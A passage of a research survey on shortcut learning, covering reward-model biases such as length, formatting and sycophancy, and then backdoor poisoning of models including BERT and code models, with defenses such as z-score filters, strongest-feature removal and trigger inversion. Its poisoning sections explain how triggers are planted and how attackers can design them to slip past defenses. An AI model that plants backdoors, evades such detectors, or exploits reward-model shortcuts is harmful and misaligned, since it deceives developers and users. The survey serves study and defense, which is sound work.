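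The features can also define groups for debiasing, so people don't have to label the groups themselves. One debiasing method uses a bias-only model, a deliberately limited model that captures the shortcuts, to steer the main model away from them during training. This method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, though BERT still got only 19% of the subsequence non-entailments right. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 78.6%.

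Ravuru and Srivastava refitted BERT's final layer on balanced groups from CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled toxic or not. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study that used human group labels reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%. Without using those labels, the method found features for six of the benchmark's eight demographic groups, but missed "male" and "female".

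The method still needs human judgment to decide whether a feature is a shortcut. In CivilComments, the feature with the largest effect on BERT was the presence of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are surely part of what makes a comment toxic, so relying on them is not obviously a shortcut.

### Reward models

A reward model is a classifier that predicts which of two answers people prefer. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one "chosen" and one "rejected", and it learns to give the chosen answer a higher score. The usual loss is the logistic loss from the analysis of gradient starvation, with the difference between the two scores as the margin. If the chosen answers tend to be longer, the model can use length as a shortcut, just as an image classifier can use the water behind a bird. The consequences may be worse for a reward model, because developers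 then train a language model to produce answers that score highly, and this training rewards the language model for exploiting the shortcut.

Researchers have measured several such preferences in reward models. In 2024, Singhal and colleagues linked higher rewards to longer answers, and in 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that reward models favor formatting such as lists and bold text. Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and found that preference models sometimes choose a persuasive answer that agrees with the user's mistaken belief over a correct one.

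Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first two steps of UNMASK to RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, and searched each of its six subsets separately. The table lists some of the features they found. The values in the last column are approximate and are calculated from their odds ratios.

| Subset | Feature of the answer | Outcome | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 82% | 42% |
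| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 81% | 41% |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 89% | 24% |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 86% | 21% |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen | 47% | 24% |

These are correlations in the benchmark. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test a reward model, so the table does not show that any model uses these features. Long answers and bullet points usually lose in the Focus subset, whereas the earlier studies found that reward models tend to give them higher scores. A reward model with this bias would therefore do badly on Focus, which makes the subset work somewhat like a challenge set for length and formatting.

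Some of the features may not be spurious. An apology and refusal is often the right response to a dangerous request, which could explain why apologetic refusals did well in the Safety subset. In the Ties subset, answers that named a Harry Potter house were more likely to be chosen. Ravuru and Srivastava call this noise from a particular topic, but the names may have been the correct answers to a question about the houses.

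None of the listed features measures agreement with the user. Ravuru and Srivastava compare the refusals in the Safety subset to sycophancy, but refusing a request is not agreeing with the user. Detecting agreement requires comparing the meaning of the user's opinion with that of the answer, which is difficult to do in a line of code. A challenge set could directly test whether a reward model favors agreement by giving it the same two answers twice and changing only the user's opinion in the prompt.

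### Unfamiliar sentences and untested shortcuts

HANS is a sharp test of whether a model relies on word overlap, because such a model should get one half of the pairs right and the other half wrong. But its template sentences can be odd, as in "The lawyer by the actor ran", so models may also fail because the text is unfamiliar. People found HANS hard too, with crowd workers scoring 76%, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study.

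The errors suggest that unfamiliarity was not the models' main problem. The crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), while nearly all of the models' errors were on non-entailments. McCoy and colleagues had also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in each grammatical construction they needed.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the MNLI training data. Most of the models now did very well on HANS, so they had been capable of the task. However, they might only have memorized the templates, so the researchers repeated the experiment with some templates left out of training. BERT handled several of the missing types correctly, but it scored 0% on entailments with a passive premise, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor", which entails "The actor advised the lawyer". The added data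 still contained many passive premises paired with sentences they did not entail, and BERT had probably learned a new shortcut from them, treating the passive itself as a sign of non-entailment.

A good score on a challenge set is evidence only about the shortcut it tests. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, RoBERTa with standard training got 81% of the lexical-overlap non-entailments right but only 30% of the subsequence ones, although both come from HANS. Other shortcuts do not depend on particular words. *SCISSOR* (2025) gives the example of a review classifier that treats any mention of food as a positive sign. A challenge set about negation or word overlap would not reveal this shortcut, and UNMASK could easily miss it because UNMASK considers only patterns GPT-4o can express as code.

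## Poisoning experiments: backdoor triggers as planted shortcuts

Most of the shortcuts described so far got into the data by accident, and researchers planted the rest to study them. An attacker can also plant a shortcut to exploit it. The attacker adds a backdoor trigger to a small share of the training examples and usually changes their labels to one chosen class. The trained model predicts that class when the trigger appears but otherwise works normally.

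*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that people who pay others to train their networks risk getting one with a backdoor. One of its examples was a US street sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they had a special sticker on them. The network matched the best available ones when tested on the user's own validation images, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor. The backdoor could persist even after the network was retrained for another task, where the trigger lowered accuracy by 25% on average.

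### How a trigger differs from a natural shortcut

An attacker wants a backdoored model to have high clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and a high attack success rate, which is the share of inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class when the trigger is added. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses these terms to show that a trigger meets the formal definition of a spurious feature. The trigger always appears with the attacker's label in the poisoned data but has no bearing on the correct label elsewhere.

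Triggers still differ from natural shortcuts in several ways, as a comparison with the thousand bird photographs shows.

| | Background in the bird photographs | Typical backdoor trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | None, since waterbirds live near water | An attacker chooses the pattern and the class |
| Training examples that carry it | All have a background, and half show water | Often 1% to 5%, though some experiments use 20% |
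| How well it predicts the label | Right in 98% of photographs | Right in 100% of the examples that carry it |
| Effect on ordinary test accuracy | Small, because 2% of test photographs are exceptions | None, because clean test data contains no triggers |

Training also favors natural shortcuts and planted triggers for different reasons. A water background is an easy way to predict labels that the bird would also predict. In a poisoned image with a wrong label, the core feature does not predict the assigned label, so a model can fit the image only by learning the trigger or memorizing the image. Gradient starvation, in which easy features use up the learning signal, does not prevent this, because the loss on poisoned images stays high until the model fits them.

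Testing on held-out data can even favor the backdoored model. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes, the attacker has poisoned a random 1% of it, and the user sets part of it aside for testing. About 0.9% of the test images then have a trigger and a wrong label. A backdoored model predicts these wrong labels, so it can score almost a percentage point higher than a model that ignores the trigger.

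### The argument that a trigger is just another feature

Many defenses treat poisoned examples as outliers and try to remove them before training. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that this cannot work in general. Statisticians can find planted data points when they know something about the genuine ones, for example that they roughly follow a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, and without one, the paper argues, a trigger is indistinguishable from features already in the data.

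They support this with two demonstrations on ImageNet. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto training photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a photograph of something else then pushed the model's prediction toward "cat". The labels were all still correct and the images were at least somewhat realistic, so a person checking the altered photographs would have seen only cats wearing hats.

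The other demonstration needed no change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph made an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball". An earlier study had found that deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. The tennis ball is hardly a shortcut, since it is the core feature of its class and the altered photograph does contain one. This supports the argument, because a detector that flagged every pattern able to change a prediction would also flag core features.

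The demonstrations do not amount to a proof of impossibility. They do lead to the conclusion that Eisenstein reached for text, that knowledge of the data alone cannot settle which features are spurious. Every defense therefore has to assume something, and Khaddaj and colleagues list what earlier ones assumed:

- **Poisoned examples look different inside the network.** An attacker who knows about the defense can design a trigger that avoids this.
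- **The trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch.** The hats do not fit this description.
- **Poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones.** This can fail when the poisoned examples have correct labels.
- **Common features are enough for good accuracy.** This allows a guarantee against small attacks, but real datasets also contain rare features that matter, so the guarantee covers only a few poisoned examples if accuracy is to stay competitive.

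### Measuring the strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as a function that returns 1 if an input has some property and 0 otherwise. The feature's support is the set of training examples for which it returns 1. For a red square in the corner, the support is all the training images with that square.

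The feature's output function, g(k), describes how models perform on examples with the feature when exactly k examples in their training data have it. To calculate it, one trains many models on random subsets of the data, selects those whose subset contained k such examples, and averages their output on examples with the feature that they did not see in training. The output here is the margin, which is positive when the model predicts the example's label. The feature's k-strength is the gain from one more example:

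s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If the average margin on red-square images rises from −3 with 200 such images in training to 1 with 300, the red square's strength averages 0.04 per image over that range. By this measure, grass is a weak feature and a rare dog breed is a strong one, because one more photograph of the breed noticeably improves recognition of it.

The researchers put a small red square on a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and changed their labels to class 0. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. The more red-square images a model had trained on, the more strongly it assigned other red-square images to class 0. The number of red-square images in training did not affect its output on images without the square.

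The square was on 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or 1%. A random half of the training set contains about 250 of them, and about 95% of such halves contain between 228 and 272. The experiment therefore measures the trigger's strength only when about 250 training images have the square, not across the whole range from 0 to 500.

### Is the trigger the strongest feature?

The argument for the assumption starts with what a successful attack requires: the model should not respond to the trigger without poisoned examples, so g(0) is low, but should respond strongly with all p of them, so g(p) is high. The trigger's strength must therefore be high somewhere between 0 and p. If another feature with equally large support were stronger, an attacker could have used it instead, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason why a defense should then flag the planted trigger first.

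This reasoning guarantees high strength at some point on the curve, but the defense works only if strength is high at the point where it is measured. In one of eight experiments on CIFAR-10, it was not. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, or 2,500, so the random halves used for training still contained about 1,250 each. With that many, the models learned the trigger completely, so one more example made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was essentially zero. Strength estimates separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of 60.9%, little better than guessing, compared with at least 97.0% in the other seven experiments. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUC to 99.3%. The researchers could recognize the failure because they knew which images they had poisoned, which a defender would not know.

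Even the high values are only an indirect test of the assumption. They show that the number of poisoned images in training affects poisoned images more than clean ones, but showing that no other feature is stronger would require a search over all features.

The defense carries out such a search using an approximation called a datamodel, a linear formula that predicts a model's output on one example from which examples are in its training data. The formula gives each training example a weight for its effect. A group's strength is roughly the average effect of its members on one another, minus the average effect of all other training examples on them. If red-square images raise each other's margins by 0.04 on average and other images raise them by 0.001, the strength is 0.039. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that if the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough gap and the datamodels are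 accurate enough, the strongest group of the right size is exactly the set of poisoned images.

Finding that group exactly is computationally infeasible, and a defender does not know its size. The researchers start with a random group and keep swapping members for non-members as long as this increases the group's strength. They repeat this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes and score each image by how often it ends up in a group. These scores separated poisoned from clean images with AUCs from 74.4% to 95.5%. The researchers remove the highest-scoring 10% of images, or 20% in the experiment above, and train a new model on the rest.

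The table shows accuracy on test images that all carry the trigger. It includes inverse self-paced learning, an earlier defense that assumes poisoned examples do not help with clean ones.

| Labels of poisoned images | Share poisoned | No defense | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.5% | 19.9% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong | 5% | 12.9% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
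| Wrong | 1.5% | 49.6% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Wrong | 5% | 10.7% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Correct | 1.5% | 75.6% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| Correct | 5% | 41.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct | 5% | 71.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| Correct | 10% | 52.1% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

Removing the strongest feature worked against all eight attacks. The earlier defense did slightly better against the first six but worse against the last two, where the poisoned images had correct labels and the defense's assumption is most doubtful. Attacks with correct labels also did less damage at the same poisoning rate, as expected if wrong labels force a model to learn the trigger.

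Removing the strongest feature lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points, while the earlier defense lowered it by less than one. This is probably partly because the newer method discards more clean data. When 1.5% of the images are poisoned and the method removes 10%, at least 85% of the removed images are clean. The method also requires 100,000 small networks for each dataset, so it is more useful for studying triggers than as a practical defense for large models.

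### Finding triggers by their correlation with the label

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, use a much cheaper method for text that does not require training a model. They count how often each word appears with each label and remove training texts that contain words with extreme correlations. For a given word and label, the score is

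z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of training texts that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those texts that have the label, and p is the share of all training texts that have it.

Suppose half of a set of movie reviews are negative. An attacker inserts a nonsense trigger word into 400 reviews, all labeled negative. Its z-score is (1 − 0.5) / √(0.25/400) = 0.5/0.025 = 20. The word "dull" appears in 100 reviews, 90 of them negative, so its z-score is (0.9 − 0.5) / √(0.25/100) = 0.4/0.05 = 8. The trigger stands out because it is frequent and appears with only one label, a combination that is rare among ordinary words.

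A natural shortcut can stand out just as much. In the bird photographs, water appears in 500 images, 98% of which show waterbirds, so its z-score is about 21. A perfectly reliable feature of the birds themselves would score about 22, so the z-score cannot distinguish a shortcut from a core feature. He and colleagues follow Gardner and colleagues' view that legitimate words should be evenly spread across labels, although Eisenstein used a toy grammar to show that this is almost impossible in real text. In practice they avoid the problem by flagging only words whose z-scores lie about 18 standard deviations or more from the average of all words' z-scores.

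He and colleagues tested the method on BERT with 20% of the training texts poisoned. They used four datasets and three kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence, and a fixed grammatical structure into which the attacker paraphrases the text. The last kind, called a syntactic trigger, has no particular word to count, so they also calculated z-scores for grammatical patterns, taken from the tree that represents each sentence's structure.

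With both kinds of z-score, the filter found every text that contained a trigger word or sentence. The attack success rate fell from almost 100% to about the level of a model trained on clean data. That level is above zero because even a clean model makes mistakes and a trigger can garble a text. The filter also discarded between 3.5% and 37.6% of the clean texts. Counting words alone was enough against rare-word triggers and discarded at most 3.6% of the clean texts.

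Syntactic triggers were harder to remove:

| Dataset | Poisoned texts missed | Clean texts discarded | Attack success, no defense | Attack success after filtering | Attack success on a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (movie reviews) | 0.5% | 26.5% | 95.9% | 29.7% | 16.9% |
| OLID (offensive language) | 1.2% | 24.1% | 99.9% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| AG News (news topics) | 7.2% | 32.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 4.1% |
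| QNLI (questions and answers) | 0.5% | 10.2% | 99.1% | 19.1% | 3.9% |

On AG News, the filter caught almost 93% of the 21,600 poisoned texts but made no practical difference. The roughly 1,560 that remained made up 2.6% of the filtered training set, which was enough for BERT to learn the trigger. A detection rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a defense. Another method, which compares the model's internal representation of a text with those of known clean texts, missed only 1.1% of the poisoned texts and cut the attack success rate to 5.8%.

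The word filter also worked with fewer poisoned texts, where the task may be harder. When the attacker poisoned 1% of QNLI with a syntactic trigger, the filter reduced the attack success rate from 87.1% to 4.4%, while the two methods based on internal representations hardly helped. The filter was less effective on SST-2, where the attack success rate fell from 75.6% to 38.2%.

Discarding so much data changed accuracy on clean texts by less than 0.2 points on average. Accuracy on OLID rose by 0.3 points, and He and colleagues suggest that the filter may have removed natural spurious correlations as well. However, results varied by up to 0.5 points between runs, which is more than the gain.

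### Clean models that look backdoored

If triggers resemble ordinary features, a detector should sometimes raise a false alarm about a model that nobody has attacked. In TrojAI, a program run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, several teams built detectors and tested them on clean and backdoored models. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), shows that 126 of the 1,730 clean models in the first 12 rounds of testing, or about 7%, were each misjudged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. The share varied from 1% to 14% between rounds.

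Reese and colleagues hypothesized that these models had learned shortcuts that an attacker could exploit. They call such weaknesses "natural vulnerabilities" rather than "natural trojans" because "trojan" implies that someone intended harm. For example, schools often have soccer fields and military bases rarely do, so a classifier of aerial photographs might mistake a base with a soccer field for a school. A military that knew this could build a soccer field as camouflage.

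The hypothesis remains unproven. The researchers found that the misjudged models had often undergone more adversarial training (training on deliberately altered inputs) than other clean models. In one round, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same one of 11 datasets, a collection of grocery reviews. That dataset might contain unusually strong shortcuts, or it might just differ from the data used to build the detectors. Neither pattern appeared in every round, and many models with the same properties caused no false alarms.

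A more direct test used traffic-sign classifiers. Many detectors work by trigger inversion, which searches for a pattern that makes a model predict a chosen class. The researchers ran a similar search on clean and backdoored models to see whether clean ones had equally effective patterns. On backdoored models, the search sometimes found the planted trigger. Apart from those cases, the two kinds of model were about equally vulnerable, and no small patch on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the planted triggers. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities exist but are milder than planted ones, and did not appear to distort the program's results.

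That conclusion is sound for these traffic-sign models but does little to explain the false alarms in other rounds. The patch test used models from the eleventh round, in which detectors misjudged only one of 108 clean models. Detectors had misjudged 36 of 252 clean models in the fifth round, but the test did not include those models, which classified text.

The report also proposes a way to measure natural vulnerability. For a given class, it compares a model's error rate on images with and without an attribute that should not matter, then divides the difference by its expected random variation. In a trial on satellite images, the model's error rate on military facilities differed between pictures taken from 8 to 9 in the morning and pictures taken at other times, with a z-score of −14.3. Chance cannot explain this difference, but the hour may not be its cause. The calculation assumes that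 attributes are independent, but satellites may photograph a region at similar times of day, so the difference could come from the location instead. Reese and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and leave for later work whether models with high scores cause more false alarms.

### Natural backdoors in code models

The closest study of the link between shortcuts and accidental triggers is *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which concerns models that process computer code. Chen, Sun and colleagues call a trigger that works on a normally trained model a "natural backdoor". They used trigger inversion to find variable and function names that change a model's output, although renaming a variable does not change what a program does.

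The success of natural triggers depended heavily on the model and the task. In defect detection, where a model decides whether a piece of code is vulnerable, their average attack success rate was 68.1% for UniXcoder, 37.7% for CodeBERT and 6.4% for CodeT5. Planted triggers worked nearly 100% of the time on all three. In tasks where a model writes a summary or repairs code, no natural trigger had a success rate above 23%, and most stayed below 10%.

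The three models were only 60% to 66% accurate at defect detection, a task with two possible answers. Predictions this uncertain may be easy to flip with many kinds of input change, whether or not the model has learned a shortcut.

For code search and code summarization, Chen and colleagues checked whether the triggers came from correlations in the training data. They scored each word by how unusual its association with the target was relative to all other words. Every trigger they examined contained at least one word with an extreme score. For example, one trigger that moved code up in the results of searches mentioning "file" included the word "filename". Removing "filename" weakened the trigger much more than removing other words did, so the correlation caused at least part of the trigger's effect.

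Correlation cannot fully explain why the triggers work, because the most strongly correlated words had little effect on their own and did only slightly better than random words. The full triggers came from a search for the most effective combination, which can find weaknesses unrelated to the data. Chen and colleagues argue that natural backdoors differ from these general weaknesses because they arise from learned correlations. Their evidence supports this for individual words but not for whole triggers. They also did not report the same analysis for defect detection, where the triggers were most effective.

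In CodeBERT's last layer, a planted trigger moved an input's representation by an average distance of 7.8, compared with 2.8 for a natural trigger. Inputs with the planted trigger formed a separate cluster, while inputs with natural triggers stayed mixed with the rest. A defense that relies on such clusters will therefore tend to miss natural shortcuts.

### Using debiasing methods against backdoors, and the reverse

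Since a trigger is a spurious feature, methods developed for natural shortcuts might help with backdoors, and vice versa. The clearest success is the z-score filter, which researchers had used to remove spurious correlations from language datasets before He and colleagues applied it to backdoors. Liu and colleagues describe another defense that trains a biased model to capture the trigger, then a second model on features independent of it, much as bias-only ensembles do for natural shortcuts. But they found only a few studies that treat backdoors as spurious correlations, and they mostly recommend transferring methods between the two problems as future work.

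Last-layer retraining has had some success against a related form of poisoning, which is meant to ruin accuracy on ordinary inputs rather than plant a backdoor. People can make tiny changes to their photographs before posting them online so that networks trained on the pictures learn a useless shortcut. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, trained networks on six versions of CIFAR-10 altered in this way, then froze their features and fitted a new linear classifier. They relied on earlier evidence that such networks still learn some useful features. The method's success depended on the alteration, and it did worse on networks whose internal connections differed more from those of a clean network.

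Transfer in the other direction has been less successful. Chen and colleagues tried five backdoor defenses on their natural triggers. The table gives the average attack success rate in defect detection.

| Defense | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Activation clustering: remove training examples that form a small cluster inside the network | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
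| KillBadCode: remove training code with words that make it less predictable | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% |
| DeCE: change the loss to limit overfitting | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% |
| CodePurify: remove suspicious words from inputs | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% |
| Unlearning: retrain on examples that break the link between trigger and label | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

Only unlearning worked consistently across tasks, and it hardly affected the models' normal performance. But it requires a list of triggers, and the tests used triggers from the same search that produced the list. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who found a different trigger might still succeed.

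Defenses that delete suspicious examples face a more basic problem with natural shortcuts. Deleting every image with a red square would remove few images, but deleting every bird photograph with water in it would leave 490 landbirds and only ten waterbirds, all on land.

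## Tests of the tools that look for shortcuts

When a search finds no shortcut, either the model has none or the search missed it. Researchers can tell these cases apart when they plant the shortcuts themselves, because they then know which models rely on one. A good tool should find the planted shortcut and report nothing for a similar model that does not use it.

### Relevance maps and SpRAy

A relevance map scores each pixel by its contribution to one prediction. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a common way to calculate one, layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward from the network's output. Suppose the output for "waterbird" is 4, and two neurons in the layer below contribute 3 and 1 to it. These neurons get relevances of 3 and 1. The method then divides each neuron's relevance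 among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions, and so on down to the pixels. The pixel scores therefore add up to 4. If most of that total falls on the water, the classifier is probably using the background.

Scores can also be negative. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to recognize smiles in photographs where a watermark was usually bolder if the person was smiling. For one unsmiling face with a bold watermark, the mouth counted toward "not smiling" and the watermark counted against that label.

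Each saliency map explains only one prediction, but people use maps to draw conclusions about the whole model. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a hospital watermark on chest X-rays. The claim that a model relies on the watermark applies to every image that has one, not just the few that were inspected. Maps that show no sign of a shortcut are weak evidence that the model doesn't use one, since the inspected images may not contain the shortcut.

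SpRAy, the method that revealed the padding shortcut in aeroplane photographs, calculates a map for every image and measures how similar the maps are. Two maps at a distance d have a similarity of exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. SpRAy links each map to its nearest neighbors, uses these links to give each map a few coordinates that place closely linked maps near each other, and then applies an ordinary clustering method to the coordinates. A person looks at each cluster to work out which strategy it represents. When Delzer and Bender colored half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset red, SpRAy sorted the zeros into two clusters, one where the model relied on color and one where it relied on shape.

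SpRAy can also use relevance scores from deeper layers, which helps when two cues occupy the same pixels, such as a color cast and a background texture. Users do not need to suspect a particular feature beforehand, but Delzer and Bender report that SpRAy works poorly on complex features and very small minority groups.

### Edits, error clusters and learned splits

A counterfactual edit changes one feature of an input to see whether the prediction changes, as in the tests of the horse tag and of the text features that Ravuru and Srivastava studied. In both tests, someone had to suspect a feature first. Counterfactual explainers instead search for a minimal change that reverses the model's decision, and a person compares the altered input with the original. This can suggest a shortcut nobody had thought of, but the change may be hard to interpret.

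Other tools look for patterns in a model's mistakes. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) summarizes DOMINO as a tool that finds groups of inputs on which a model systematically fails and describes each group in words. In the bird example, a classifier that used only the background would make all its errors on birds in the unusual setting. If the test set had no such birds, there would be no errors to group. Errors can also cluster around birds that are simply hard to recognize. The method in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* does not need counterexamples, because it searches a classifier's weights for signs of a spurious correlation.

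Bao and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, use two networks to split a dataset so that a model trained on one part fails on the other. The Splitter first assigns each example at random to a training part or a test part. The Predictor learns the task from scratch on the training part and then classifies the test part. The Splitter learns from the results, so that the test part keeps examples like those the Predictor misclassified and the training part receives examples like those it classified correctly. The process repeats until the gap in accuracy between the two parts stops growing.

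Two penalties discourage trivial solutions. The first keeps about 75% of the examples in the training part, so the Predictor has enough to learn from. The second keeps the mix of labels similar in both parts, since a Predictor trained on only one label would fail on the other.

On MNLI, a BERT model scored 79.4% on the test part of a random split but 27.8%, worse than guessing, on the test part of the learned split. In Waterbirds, the link between landbirds and land was even stronger in the learned training part than in the full dataset. Bao and Barzilay also tried Tox21, a collection of chemical compounds with results from several toxicity tests. The Splitter put 58% of the compounds that were active in one test into the training part, but only 17% of those that were also active in a second test, even though it never received the second test's results.

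A large gap does not prove there is a shortcut, because mislabeled examples could also cause it. A Splitter that recognized the deliberately mislabeled quarter of Colored MNIST could put all of it in the test part without violating either constraint. A Predictor that read every digit correctly would then score close to zero on that part. Someone still has to examine the two parts to find out how they differ.

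### A test of explanations on unsuspected shortcuts

The horse tag suggests that explanations can reveal shortcuts, but several studies have found that people struggle to use them for this. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a controlled test with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three cues in a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty.

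Image edits were used to confirm which models relied on a cue. The cue was added to images that a model had not assigned to a chosen class, to see how many the model would then assign to that class. A model counted as relying on the cue if it moved more than 85% of these images to the class. Normal models moved fewer than 10% for every cue and class.

The researchers tested three kinds of explanation. The first was relevance maps, calculated in four ways. The second was TCAV, for which the user supplies images that contain a concept, such as a tag. TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal features that separates these images from others, then measures how strongly the prediction responds to a change in that direction. The third kind ranks training images by their influence on a prediction.

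Adebayo and colleagues scored the relevance maps by their visual similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. The first number in each cell is for a model that relied on the tag, and the second is for one that did not. Both numbers come from images that had the tag.

| Type of relevance map | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
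| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps usually highlighted the tag when the model used it, but often highlighted it almost as strongly when the model ignored it. On dog images, gradient maps matched the ideal slightly better for the normal model. Guided backpropagation was best at finding the tag but also among the most prone to false alarms. None of the maps reliably revealed the blur.

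The researchers compared the two models' maps on images without the tag, to represent a user who does not know about it. If the maps look alike, the user cannot detect the shortcut from them. The similarity was between 0.64 and 0.75 for guided backpropagation, but only 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods, which is weak by the study's own guideline. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. This seems right in practice, since a user has no normal model to compare with and a difference on untagged images would not point to a tag. But the scores alone do not prove it, because they are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two normal models' maps would be.

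TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised no false alarms. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only legitimate medical concepts, its scores were too similar to tell the two kinds of model apart. The ranking of training images responded to all three cues, but only a user who knew the cue could choose the right image to explain.

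Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
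|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who saw TCAV scores and had been warned rejected the shortcut model. SmoothGrad and TCAV made a difference even without a warning, as the median rating fell from 4 for the normal model to 3 for the shortcut model. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer could easily deploy a model with that rating.

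Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut the user already suspects, but are ineffective for finding an unknown one. In comparing maps, they assume that the user sees only images without the cue, which may make their results too pessimistic for visible shortcuts. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, so someone who inspected ten at random would have an 89% chance of seeing the tag at least once. They might then notice the tag on the map, although they would still need to edit the image to rule out a false alarm.

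### Evidence that explanations contain more than people notice

Replying in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that the earlier measures are hard to interpret and, in the subtitle, that some explanations "may be effective". They tested the measures on artificial relevance maps for a simple task with a planted stripe. Perfect maps scored 1.000 for finding the known stripe, but maps of random noise scored 0.965.

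They propose training a classifier to analyze the explanations instead. For each planted cue, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested how accurately it could identify the kind of model behind explanations from the other 60. An accuracy of 50% would mean it had found no useful information.

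The classifier's accuracy was 98.7% to 100% with relevance maps for pictures of three-dimensional shapes, and 71.7% to 83.1% with maps for simpler flat shapes. Across both datasets, its accuracy was 67.5% to 88.7% with influential training images and 56.9% to 74.4% with a method that extracts concepts. Relevance maps for the three-dimensional shapes were almost perfectly informative even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to other classes, although people could see nothing unusual in these maps.

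This is compatible with the user study, since it shows that explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut without people noticing it. It does not give an auditor a way to find an unknown shortcut, because the classifier learned from 70 models that relied on the same cue and 70 that did not. An auditor usually has one model and no list of cues to plant.

### Captioning the sounds behind a decision

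An auditor could also use language models to summarize many explanations. Bolaños and colleagues did this for audio classifiers in September 2026, with a pipeline that has four steps:

1. It divides each clip into segments of a tenth of a second, masks different combinations of them, and fits a simple model that estimates how much each segment affects the classifier's output.
2. It keeps the most important tenth of the clip and silences the rest.
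3. Six audio-language models describe what remains.
4. A language model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips per class into five concepts for each of the six models. The pipeline keeps a concept if at least three of the six support it.

To test the pipeline, the researchers chose five target sounds and paired each with a sound that often accompanies it, such as laughter with applause. For each pair, they built one dataset in which every clip of the target sound also contained the accompanying sound and one in which none did. A classifier trained on the first dataset had learned a shortcut if it did significantly worse without the accompanying sound. Recall in the table is the average for the target sound and for all other sounds.

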